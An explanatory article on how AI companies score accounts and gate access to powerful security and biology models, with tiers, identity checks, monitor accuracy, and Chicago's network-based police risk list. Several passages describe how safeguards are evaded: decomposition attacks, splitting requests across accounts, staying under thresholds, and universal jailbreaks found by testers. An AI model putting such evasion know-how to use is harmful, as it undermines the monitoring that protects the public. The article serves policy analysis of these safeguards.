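# Account-Level Risk Scoring for Access to Powerful AI Models

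## What an account risk score is

An account-level risk score is an estimate of how likely an account's user is to misuse an AI model. The company that runs the model updates the score as new information comes in. Some companies with powerful models now adjust what a user may do according to the account's record: what the user has asked for, which other accounts share its details, and whether the user has proved who they are.

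The practice has grown as models have become more capable, especially in computer security and biology, where much of the knowledge that protects people can also be used to harm them. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve some abilities of their strongest models for users they have vetted, and restrict accounts whose use looks dangerous. Whether they should rely on trust scores to do this is an open question. Police forces that ranked people by predicted violence and banks that must establish who their customers are have years of experience with versions of this question.

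### From signal to gate

In a hypothetical case, a hospital sends Ines, a freelance security researcher, some ransomware, a malicious program that locks files and demands payment. She spends a week analyzing it with an AI model. On Monday she asks what a stretch of its code does, on Tuesday how it avoids antivirus software, and on Wednesday how it spreads between machines. On Thursday she has the model rewrite the routine that scrambles files so she can test a way to unscramble them. An automated monitor reads every exchange and labels some potentially risky, but none is bad enough to block.

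Suppose the company uses a simple rule. Each risky label adds one point to the account, points expire after seven days, and while an account has 20 or more points, every request has to pass a slower second check. Ines gets 3 points on Monday, 5 on Tuesday, 4 on Wednesday, 6 on Thursday and 4 on Friday, for a total of 22. The second check now applies even to her harmless requests, such as one for help with an invoice. She sees a notice about the delay, an offer to retry on a weaker model, and a link to a programme for verified security professionals. If she goes back to the ransomware on Saturday, the checks continue. If she leaves it alone all weekend, her score drops to 19 when Monday's 3 points expire, and the checks stop.

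The points and the threshold are made up, but the rest is close to what OpenAI tells its customers. On a help page about safety checks for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says that a high volume of recent security or biology requests that its systems rate as potentially risky can trigger additional checks on everything an account sends, on any subject. The checks end when recent risky activity drops, and new risky activity prolongs them. A user who is notified of the checks has not necessarily broken any rule.

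Four terms describe what happened to Ines. A *signal* is a piece of information that feeds into a score. Each of her risky labels was a conduct signal, which comes from how an account is used. Network signals come from links to other accounts, such as a shared payment card, and identity signals come from documents and registers. The *score* is her running total. A *gate* is a rule that uses what the company knows about an account to give it more, less or no access. The gate applied to Ines was "at 20 points, check everything". An *access tier* is a level of access with its own models, limits and entry requirements. Ines was on the ordinary tier, and the programme behind the link would move her to a higher one, where malware work is blocked less often.

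The score and the gate are separate choices, and a company can get one right and the other wrong. If the threshold had been 25, Ines's week would have been undisturbed, even though her estimated risk would have been the same.

Real scores are less simple than a count of points. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model in September 2026, OpenAI writes that it uses "a variety of signals" to assess an account's overall potential for misuse. Accounts that reach certain thresholds may go to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a human one. The thresholds differ between products and change over time, and the card does not give them. A score can also be a label instead of a number. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to "accounts assessed as higher risk", and a label with two values is enough to make that distinction.

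### Filters, ban lists and credentials

A message filter classifies a single message or answer. Filters supply many of a risk score's signals, so people easily confuse the two. For Astra, OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation to find those that touch on security or biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides which responses to block. If a filter like this had stopped Ines's request on Thursday and the company had kept no score, it would have assessed Friday's request without taking Thursday's into account.

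An account risk score is a guess about what a user may do. It can rise or fall, and a company can keep one for every account, including the great majority whose users have done nothing wrong. A ban list, by contrast, records decisions already made. An account is either on the list or not, and a listed account stays there until somebody removes it.

A *credential* is something the user presents, such as a passport, proof of employment or a professional licence. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a system that relies only on credentials and does not estimate how dangerous each user is. The company sorts what a model can produce into categories of sensitive knowledge and sets an entry requirement for each. In the paper's biology example, basic facts are open to all, protocols for gene editing require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins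 require a biosafety certificate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar arrangement that checks permission only when a user tries to use a dual-use ability, meaning one that serves both harmless and harmful ends. Everyone else can use the same model without a check.

The US standards agency NIST makes two distinctions between ways of deciding who gets access to company networks, SecurityWeek reports. A criteria-based decision requires the requester to meet a set of conditions, while a score-based one requires the weighted evidence to reach a threshold. A singular decision considers only the current request, while a contextual one also considers the requester's history. Wybitul's scheme is criteria-based, and the gate that caught Ines is score-based and contextual.

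Companies use credentials and monitoring together, so they still watch what users do after approving them. On the page for its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic tells ordinary users that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, and invites security professionals to apply for one of three higher tiers. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access after approving it, and by default it keeps the data it needs to look for misuse within the programme.

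### Why companies look beyond the single message

The wording of a request often does not show whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone who plans to break into a system that runs it. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. A filter that has only the text of the request must either answer both users or refuse both.

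Harm can also be spread across many messages, none of which is harmful alone. Wybitul describes decomposition attacks, in which a user breaks a request that any model would refuse into harmless-looking questions that it will answer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers faced this problem when the company first let Claude operate a computer. A user who tells the model to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. The researchers had a model summarise each interaction, then combine hundreds of those summaries, usually all from one user, into a report with a harm rating and pointers to typical interactions. Human reviewers start from this report. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*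 (2025), by August 2025 the company was also using the method to find harmful cyber activity that breaks its rules only in aggregate.

It is less clear how much harm of this kind there was to find. Apart from the activity of known testers, Sumers and colleagues had seen nothing worse than a limited amount of advertising spam. Raters judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to decide whether harm was involved, but the accuracy of the reports on whole users, which account-level judgements rely on, was harder to measure. In early 2025 the argument for monitoring accounts was mostly about what more capable models would make possible. Models have since become much more capable, and OpenAI lists among its threats for Astra a user who combines permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow.

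An account's record can reveal harm spread over many messages, but only if they all come from that account. Someone who splits the messages among ten accounts can leave ten unremarkable records, so companies look for links between accounts.

A longer record helps much less in judging intent than one might expect. A week of Ines taking ransomware apart looks much like a week of a criminal improving it. Both ask how it hides and spreads, and both may say they work for a hospital. Wybitul objects to any system that infers context from what users type, because an adversary can make the context up. Ines's contract with the hospital distinguishes her from the criminal, but it lies outside the chat. In the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" that may flag valuable defensive work, and gives this as its reason for expanding the programmes for verified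 users. Scores are suited to harm that builds up over time, but a credential works better for ambiguous requests from honest specialists.

### Being listed and applying

A police risk list ranks named people by their predicted involvement in crime, as offenders or as victims. The best known was Chicago's. These lists are the obvious warning for anyone who wants to score AI users, because they also use records of past conduct and associations to make predictions about individuals, although the people on them had not applied for anything.

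Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to identify a customer and to assess and monitor the risk they pose, before and during service. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes how AI companies could do the same for users of models with dangerous abilities. The companies could verify users' identity, ask about the intended use, build a risk profile, watch for suspicious patterns and report them to the police. The security blogger Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, sees Anthropic's verification programme as the same idea as a bank's identity check. One difference is that a bank checks customers before it opens an account, while Anthropic's programme checks people who want more than an ordinary account allows.

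Police risk lists and bank customer checks differ in who starts the process, who supplies the evidence and what is at stake. Police start a list themselves and fill it from records they already hold. The person listed may never hear of it, and a high rank brings attention they cannot decline. A bank's customer starts the process by applying for an account, supplies the evidence, knows about the check and can walk away. A mistaken refusal denies the customer a service they wanted, which can be serious, while a mistaken listing burdens someone who asked for nothing. The contrast is sharpest when the customer applies and weakens afterwards, because the bank keeps monitoring the account without the customer requesting it.

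Access to AI models combines the two. Users choose to open an account, as bank customers do, but the company then scans all of them, though they haven't requested a score or provided evidence for one. Verification applies to users who ask for more access and to those the company tells to get verified. Until Friday, Ines was like a person on a list. She becomes an applicant when she clicks the link, which she does because of her score.

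OpenAI's age prediction, which is applied to every user, is the most fully described example of this mixture, although it concerns age and not misuse. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model looks at how long an account has existed, the times of day when its user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. If it estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT automatically restricts sensitive content. Adults who are misjudged can remove the restrictions by sending a selfie to an identity-checking firm. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that the estimate can override a birth date given at sign-up. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the restrictions.

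### What a company can do with a score

The mildest response is one the user never notices, such as closer monitoring. The next is to delay an answer during further checks, which OpenAI's guide for developers calls an "initial, lower-consequence intervention". OpenAI may also prompt the user to apply for a trusted access programme, which asks for identification without yet restricting their access. Stronger responses make the service worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) mentions sending prompts to less capable models. With Astra, the company can leave a higher-risk account on the strong model but make that model more cautious, so it refuses most of the dual-use security work it would do for other people.

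An account can also lose access. Under the rules OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. For OpenAI's more recent security models, *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access, which a customer can ask support to lift before a seven-day period ends. The "account" may be a company whose product serves thousands of people. OpenAI can act against one person if the company labels each end user's traffic with a separate identifier. Otherwise, everyone may lose access. The most severe penalties are suspension and a permanent ban. Blocking an end user's identifier is especially severe because, according to the developer guide, OpenAI "cannot currently unblock" it.

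A score high enough to justify a delay may be far too low to justify a ban. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is dangerous, *B* the harm a response prevents if they are, and *C* the harm it causes if they are harmless. The response is justified when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). Suppose a delay would cause Ines 1 unit of harm and would prevent 50 units of harm from a criminal. The delay is justified once *p* passes about 2%. If a ban would cause her 200 units of harm, because she would lose the hospital's contract, and would prevent 300 from a criminal, it is justified only above 40%. On these invented figures, an account with a 10% chance of misuse should get the delay and keep its access.

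The same formula can favour banning an account on weak evidence if the feared harm is large enough. Someone worried about an engineered pathogen might replace 300 with 20,000, which would lower the threshold for a ban to about 1%. This assumes that the ban prevents the harm, but a banned user may return under another name. OpenAI tells developers to make sure that blocked users cannot open new accounts.

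## How AI companies decide who gets which model

In April 2025 OpenAI made it harder for banned organisations to regain access to its models through the API, the interface that outside software uses to call a model. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, an organisation verifies itself with a government ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Verifying ten organisations at once would therefore require ten IDs.

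OpenAI blamed a "small minority" of developers who deliberately break its rules, but did not tell IT Brew which threats it had in mind. One possibility is copying, since Bloomberg had reported in January 2025 that Microsoft researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, extracting large amounts of data through the API. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, called the new check a "baby step", pointing out that it verifies organisations, not their individual users, and that criminals can hijack a login after its owner has passed. OpenAI has since added checks on individuals and protection against hijacking, mainly for people who do security work.

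### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer obstacles in security work, and teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still forbids trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems without authorisation.

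In April the company said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added more tiers, the highest of which gives access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. The model can analyse compiled software without the source code, which is roughly what Ines was doing with the ransomware. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

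In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the same request gets different answers on different tiers. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. On the default tier, GPT-5.5 either stops with a notice about possible cybersecurity risk or refuses and offers safer help. With trusted access, it writes the exploit, a vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions. When the user then asks for the exploit to be run against a live address, GPT-5.5 refuses even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber breaks into a test service and reads out system details.

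OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. Access to it mostly lets a user make requests that GPT-5.5 would refuse, so how OpenAI decides whom to trust matters a great deal.

### Trust signals and objective criteria

In its April announcement, OpenAI promised to use "clear, objective criteria and methods", such as strong KYC and identity verification, and to automate them over time. It did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also wrote that risk depends on the "trust signals" around a user, but did not list them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to "trusted institutional and contextual signals" for its biology programme, in a passage about verifying institutions and reviewing what they plan to do. A trust signal therefore seems to be any fact about a user, beyond the request itself, that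 makes honest use more likely.

An identity check is objective in that two examiners with the same passport should reach the same answer. It establishes who Ines is, but not whether a hospital hired her. The current programme's criteria go further and are less objective. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion requires judgement and probably favours a large security firm over a freelancer with one client.

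"Risk considerations" is a broad term, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it includes an applicant's record of flagged requests. If it does, the flags that sent Ines to the application page would also count against her application.

OpenAI tells individual applicants that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. After a technical fault in its verification process, the company removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised, and invited their owners to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

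Individuals must also have a paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter set of login rules, with at least one physical security key. The key is a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy off it. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply, and anyone who later turns the setting off can lose approval. Organisations follow a separate process, and in May OpenAI let them attest instead that their own login system resists phishing.

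A security key is meant to stop a thief from taking over an account that OpenAI already trusts. The company includes "compromised trusted identities" in its threat model for Astra, and a hijacked account becomes more dangerous with each permission OpenAI adds to its tier. For verified individuals, the key partly addresses Litan's objection about hijacked logins. Owning one is no evidence of good intentions, because a criminal can buy a key as easily as anyone else.

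### Astra and the Daybreak tiers

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still sold the model widely, starting with a limited set of organisations and planning to add paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. It limited the model's more dangerous security work to a small group of testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, ordinary users could have Astra review code for security but not create exploits.

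Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for testing systems through authorised attacks and for controlled research into vulnerabilities.

Tests in the Astra system card indicate how much the access tier matters. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (one that demonstrates a flaw) under standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On tasks that imitate an attacker to test defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary security requests.

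Most members of Daybreak Blue do not get these benefits with Astra. By late November OpenAI had arranged the tiers as follows.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except inside an organisation approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
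| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

If Ines gets Daybreak Blue, she can study the ransomware with GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. Blue does not reduce refusals on Astra, though OpenAI says it is working on that. She cannot apply for Red because OpenAI accepts only businesses and other organisations, though a few individuals have access as an exception.

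In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits will prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to close security holes. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous abilities, offers little guidance on which users should get access. Writing about an earlier expansion of Daybreak, The Next Web observed that the framework governs capability and "does not govern who gets the keys".

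### What repeated flags do to an account

Most users never apply for access, but their conduct can still affect what access they have. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it may act when a user repeatedly tries, for example, to chain exploits together, search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, or get practical biological help that its policy forbids. It may also act on dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation". Its responses range from extra monitoring to a ban.

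OpenAI has changed its policy on the milder responses. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's guide to OpenAI's programming tool Codex, in April 2026 OpenAI sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at security work. After repeated flags, it sent every request from the account to that model until the user obtained trusted access or the restriction expired. Developers reported dozens of false alarms on Codex's public issue tracker.

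With GPT-5.6, OpenAI moved to slower checks like those that caught Ines. Users may be offered a retry on a weaker model, but OpenAI promised not to switch them silently. This is a clear improvement for people who are wrongly flagged, because they lose time rather than access to the model they pay for. However, the checks can apply across products, so a week of security work in Codex can slow down ChatGPT for the same user. Clicking "thumbs down" on a response does not lift the checks.

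Forced switching still happens. OpenAI warns that even approved Daybreak customers may see a notice that a request went to a fallback model. For Astra, OpenAI makes the model more cautious with risky accounts and also lets its monitors use more context about those accounts.

Businesses that build on the API face different rules, under which a whole organisation or a single labelled end user can lose access. For suspicious security activity, OpenAI promises human review and warnings before it cuts off a single user, but makes no such promise for organisations. It does email warnings to organisations, but under its rules for GPT-5. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data. This is sensible when there is less history to examine.

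People with ordinary accounts may also get a warning, which does not restrict them by itself. OpenAI says continued violations can lead to further restrictions or permanent account closure, and that some users must complete an identity or age check or have their accounts disabled.

### How well the monitors work

All of this depends on monitors that label conversations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that its monitors had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, which means they missed about one in five of the cybersecurity cases they should have caught. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, using borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples. Recall in everyday use could be higher or lower. The results table doesn't include a false positive rate, so Ines can't use it to find out how often people like her set the monitors off.

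SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. In the results, which OpenAI published, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

Skilled attackers may do better than these averages suggest. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6 in several rounds. OpenAI reports that in every round, often within hours, the institute found "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden cybersecurity requests. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects that more testing would find similar ones. Four private firms that tested Astra found no jailbreak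 that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

A successful jailbreak could affect an account's score as well as a single answer, because the account gets no flag for a harmful exchange that the monitor misses. However, none of the figures above measures accuracy over whole accounts. A monitor that often errs on single messages might still be useful over a hundred of them, or it might wrongly flag the same honest specialist again and again.

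### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic began by restricting access to a whole model. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company wanted defenders to have time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. This approach needs no risk score because the company chooses the organisations itself, but it excludes everyone else, including honest people who could have used the model well.

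Anthropic later moved towards wider access with controls on use. When it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June 2026, it added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals used to have a single level of access, and the company introduced the present three tiers with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Nobody needs approval to review code or patch known flaws. Organisations on the API or the Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while subscribers to the smaller plans can get only the Defense Access tier.

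Anthropic applies the same limit to independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, so Ines would face it at both companies. Her application would include details for verifying her identity, a description of her security work and an attestation that she has the security controls her tier requires. In the description, she could at least mention the hospital, which her passport doesn't show.

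Approval might still not cover everything Ines did that week. According to Cycode, a security company that joined the programme, Anthropic opens dual-use work to verified users but blocks prohibited work for everyone. Writing ransomware code is prohibited. On Thursday she had a model rewrite the routine that scrambles files, and a strict monitor could well classify that as prohibited too, whatever her reason.

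Anthropic and OpenAI are reluctant to give extra permissions to customers whose use they cannot see. In an earlier version of its programme, Anthropic told API customers with zero data retention to set up a separate workspace that kept data. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. A security firm with confidential clients may have to choose between protecting their privacy and using a more permissive model.

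### Anthropic's identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users to prove who they were. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may do this when a user wants "certain capabilities", or as part of "routine platform integrity checks" or other safety and compliance measures. An outside firm, Persona, carries out the check. The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona does not accept photocopies, digital IDs, student cards or employee badges.

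Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who users are and to meet legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on it. It also lists possible reasons for banning an account after verification, including that the user is under 18 or created the account in an unsupported location. Because a document can show a user's age, some people may lose their accounts as a result of complying with the verification request.

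Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect on 8 July. It allows the company to ask for a scan of an ID, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Spokesperson Michael Aciman said this applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal instead of being suspended outright. His description is narrower than the help page, which in June still included routine checks and access to certain capabilities. The two may describe different uses of the same check.

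Aciman's description is more interesting for risk scoring because it treats proof of identity as a remedy for suspicion. The company flags an account, and its owner can respond by providing a passport. This works well if the suspicion was about identity, for instance that one person was running many accounts. If the suspicion was about what Ines did with ransomware, her passport doesn't resolve it, although she may behave more carefully once Anthropic knows her name.

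### Google's selected partners

Google has limited its specialised security models to customers it selects. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber would go only to governments and trusted partners, through CodeMender, its tool for finding and patching flaws. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google had not yet published its selection criteria.

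Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers early access to advanced models to "high-priority defenders", such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, and reserves its cyber models for some of these partners. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* names Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber as the most advanced of these models. Ines does not belong to a favoured sector herself, although the hospital that hired her does. As with Glasswing, Google chooses organisations by what they protect and does not appear to consider a user's record.

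### What the companies have not disclosed

None of the three companies has disclosed whether it computes a single risk score for each user. OpenAI comes closest by referring to a "variety of signals" and "accounts assessed as higher risk". But its descriptions fit several separate scores or labels at least as well as one, because it uses different safeguards in Codex and the API, sets different thresholds for different products, and has thresholds for both biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic has a category for accounts that it flags without banning, but has not explained how an account gets into it.

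OpenAI has not published a list of its trust signals, their weights, or the thresholds. It keeps some details of its safeguards out of the Astra card because attackers could use them. That is a good reason to hide a threshold, since anyone who knew it could stay just below it, but a much weaker reason for not telling users whether they have a score or whether old flags count when they apply for trusted access.

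The table sets out the main gates as far as the companies have described them.

| Who is checked | Signals | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: organisations that verify for the API | Government ID, usable for one organisation every 90 days | Verified status for the organisation |
| OpenAI: accounts that use Astra | Content of conversations, repeated risky requests, signs of escalation | Extra monitoring, more refusals, restriction, suspension or ban |
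| OpenAI: individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue | Identity, age, paid plan, hardware key; other factors undisclosed | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI: organisations that apply for Daybreak Red | Identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, value to wider security | Fewer refusals on Astra; specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI: organisations that apply for biology access | Checks on the institution, review of intended use | Some higher-risk biology answers |
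| Anthropic: organisations in Project Glasswing | Role in securing critical software | Early access to Mythos models |
| Anthropic: applicants for cyber verification | Identity, description of work, attested security controls | Fewer interruptions; individuals get one tier only |
| Anthropic: some flagged accounts | Government ID, selfie, facial geometry | A chance to appeal instead of outright suspension |
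| Google DeepMind: partners in the Fairwind Program | Sector and priority as a defender; no criteria published for the July pilot | Early access; cyber models for some |

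## Judging an account by its connections

When a company notices that one card pays for ten accounts, it can piece together a harmful project that someone has split among them. The company might also raise Ines's risk score because she rents a desk in the same office as a user it banned for fraud. Both steps rely on a link between accounts, but the shared card is evidence that one person controls all ten, while the shared office shows only that Ines works in the same place as the banned user.

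The shared card is a *same-actor link*, which suggests that one actor, a person or an organisation, runs several accounts. The office connection is an *association*. Two people hold the accounts, and the company assumes that Ines is more likely to commit fraud because she is connected to someone who did.

### What a link can prove

Even when the company is certain of a link, what it can infer depends on the kind of link. If it knows that one person holds all ten accounts, whatever happens through any of them is that person's own conduct, so combining the ten records is as fair as combining one account's records from different days. But if it knows that Ines shares an office with a fraudster, it still knows nothing about what Ines does. It can only estimate her risk from how often people who share offices with fraudsters are fraudsters themselves.

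Suppose the company has banned account B for clear misuse and is 90% sure that the same person holds accounts A and B. The chance that A's holder is a misuser is then at least 90%, and investigating the link further can change that figure substantially. Now suppose instead that A and B belong to different people who share an office, and that 3% of people who share an office with a banned user are misusers, compared with 1% of all users. The link triples the estimated chance that A's holder is a misuser, but only to 3%. Confirming that they share an office doesn't change this figure, so to learn more, the company has to look at what A's holder does.

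The two kinds of suspicion also leave people with different defences. A user the company mistakes for B can show that she is somebody else, perhaps with a passport, but a user judged by association has no error to correct, because she really does share the office.

An association can still be useful evidence. Under the invented figures from Ines's case, a delay was justified above a risk of about 2% and a ban above 40%, so a user at 3% should get the delay and keep her account. Ines could lower her score by leaving the ransomware alone for a weekend, but this user may be unable to lower hers because she has no control over the person at the next desk.

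### Shootings in an arrest network

Some of the best-known evidence that associations are predictive comes from research on gun violence in Chicago. In *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2017), Green, Horel and Papachristos studied whether shootings spread from person to person like an infection. They took records of about 1.2 million arrests between 2006 and 2014, covering 462,516 people, and linked any two people whom police had arrested together. They then added records of 16,399 gunshot injuries. They analyzed the largest connected part of the network, which contained 138,163 people. About 7% of them had suffered a gunshot injury, and the victims formed clusters.

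The researchers used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. In outline, the risk that person *v* gets shot at time *t* is

λ(v, t) = μ(t) + Σ c(u, v) · f(t − s)

Here μ(t) is a background risk that varies with the season. The sum runs over every earlier shooting, each with a victim *u* and a time *s*. The term c(u, v) is larger when *u* and *v* are closer in the network, and f shrinks as time passes, so the risk added by each shooting fades. If Al is shot, the model raises the risk for Ben, whom police once arrested with Al, and raises it less for Cal, who is connected to Al only through Ben.

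The researchers used the fitted model to estimate how much of each victim's risk came from earlier shootings. They attributed 7,016 shootings, or 63%, to contagion. These victims were shot an average of 125 days after the person who had supposedly "infected" them, with a median of 83 days. The largest chain involved 469 people.

The 63% is hard to interpret because connected people may have the same outcome for reasons other than influence. They may have been alike before they met, which researchers call *homophily*. They may also face the same dangers, such as a feud on their street. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recent injuries, which also change their weight. An observer who did not know about the injuries might conclude that one friend's weight had affected the other's.

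This problem is general. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that separating influence from similarity takes strong assumptions, good data on the traits that matter, or both. Arrest files are unlikely to contain all of those traits. Green's team tested whether similarity and shared circumstances were enough to explain the pattern, and concluded that they were not. That is some evidence for contagion, but the other explanations may still have contributed. Green described the mechanism to PBS by saying that a friend of a gunshot victim is "exposed to the risk factors that led to me being shot", which sounds at least as much like shared danger as like contagion.

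The association itself is better supported. *The Transmission of Gun and Other Weapon-Involved Violence Within Social Networks*, a systematic review, found 16 studies suggesting that people are at greater risk when their relationships and networks include victims or perpetrators. The cause hardly matters for prediction, because a tie can help forecast who will get shot whether it raises that person's risk or is only a sign of it.

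Green and colleagues used three models to pick out the 1% of people at highest risk on each day. The group chosen using demographics alone included 4.3% of the victims, compared with 5.3% for the contagion model and 6.5% for a combination of the two. Adding network ties to demographics therefore increased the share of victims identified by about half, but the combined model still missed more than nine in ten. This is compatible with the 63%, because contagion could account for many shootings while adding only a little to the risk of each person near a victim.

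About a third of the people with gunshot injuries were also outside the part of the co-arrest network that the researchers analysed. Cousins, childhood friends and rivals have no tie in the data unless police arrest them together, and a rival may be the person most likely to shoot. The ties also depend on where police make arrests, and the researchers warned that lists built on such data inherit the bias of past policing.

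They had also studied the victims of shootings, not the offenders. Green told Communications of the ACM that studying "who was getting shot" made the work more a matter for public health. His team recommended offering social services to people at risk, without extra police surveillance.

### How Chicago turned ties into a score

Chicago's police were already using co-arrests to rank people when that study appeared. Earlier work by Papachristos inspired their ranking, the Strategic Subjects List, although Upturn, a group that researches predictive systems in criminal justice, notes that he did not help create it. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, and the police began using the first version in March 2013.

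That version used only two numbers, according to *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of the pilot. One was the number of a person's first-degree links, the people arrested with them who later became homicide victims. The other was the number of second-degree links, victims who were one step further away. If police arrested Dario with Eli, and separately arrested Eli with Frank, then Frank's later murder gave Dario a second-degree link, even if Dario had never met Frank.

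The model added up links over the previous five years, giving recent ones more weight, and fitted a quadratic curve, so each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. The score expressed a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim as a multiple of the general public's. Some people with many links scored in the thousands, which probably reflected the shape of the curve more than any real danger, so the developers capped the score at "500+".

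Each police district was supposed to get its 20 highest-scoring people, along with everyone who scored 500 or more. Police staff reviewed and revised the list, and the final version had 426 people. On average, they had about one first-degree link and seven second-degree links, so most of the links behind a typical score ran through another person.

The people on the list had been arrested an average of almost 19 times each. The formula counted those arrests only indirectly, in that people who were arrested more often had more chances to acquire links. Dario's score could rise because Frank had been murdered, even if Dario himself had done nothing. Although the model estimated his risk of being killed, the police treated everyone on the list as a "person of interest". Whether their attention prevented any shootings is a separate question.

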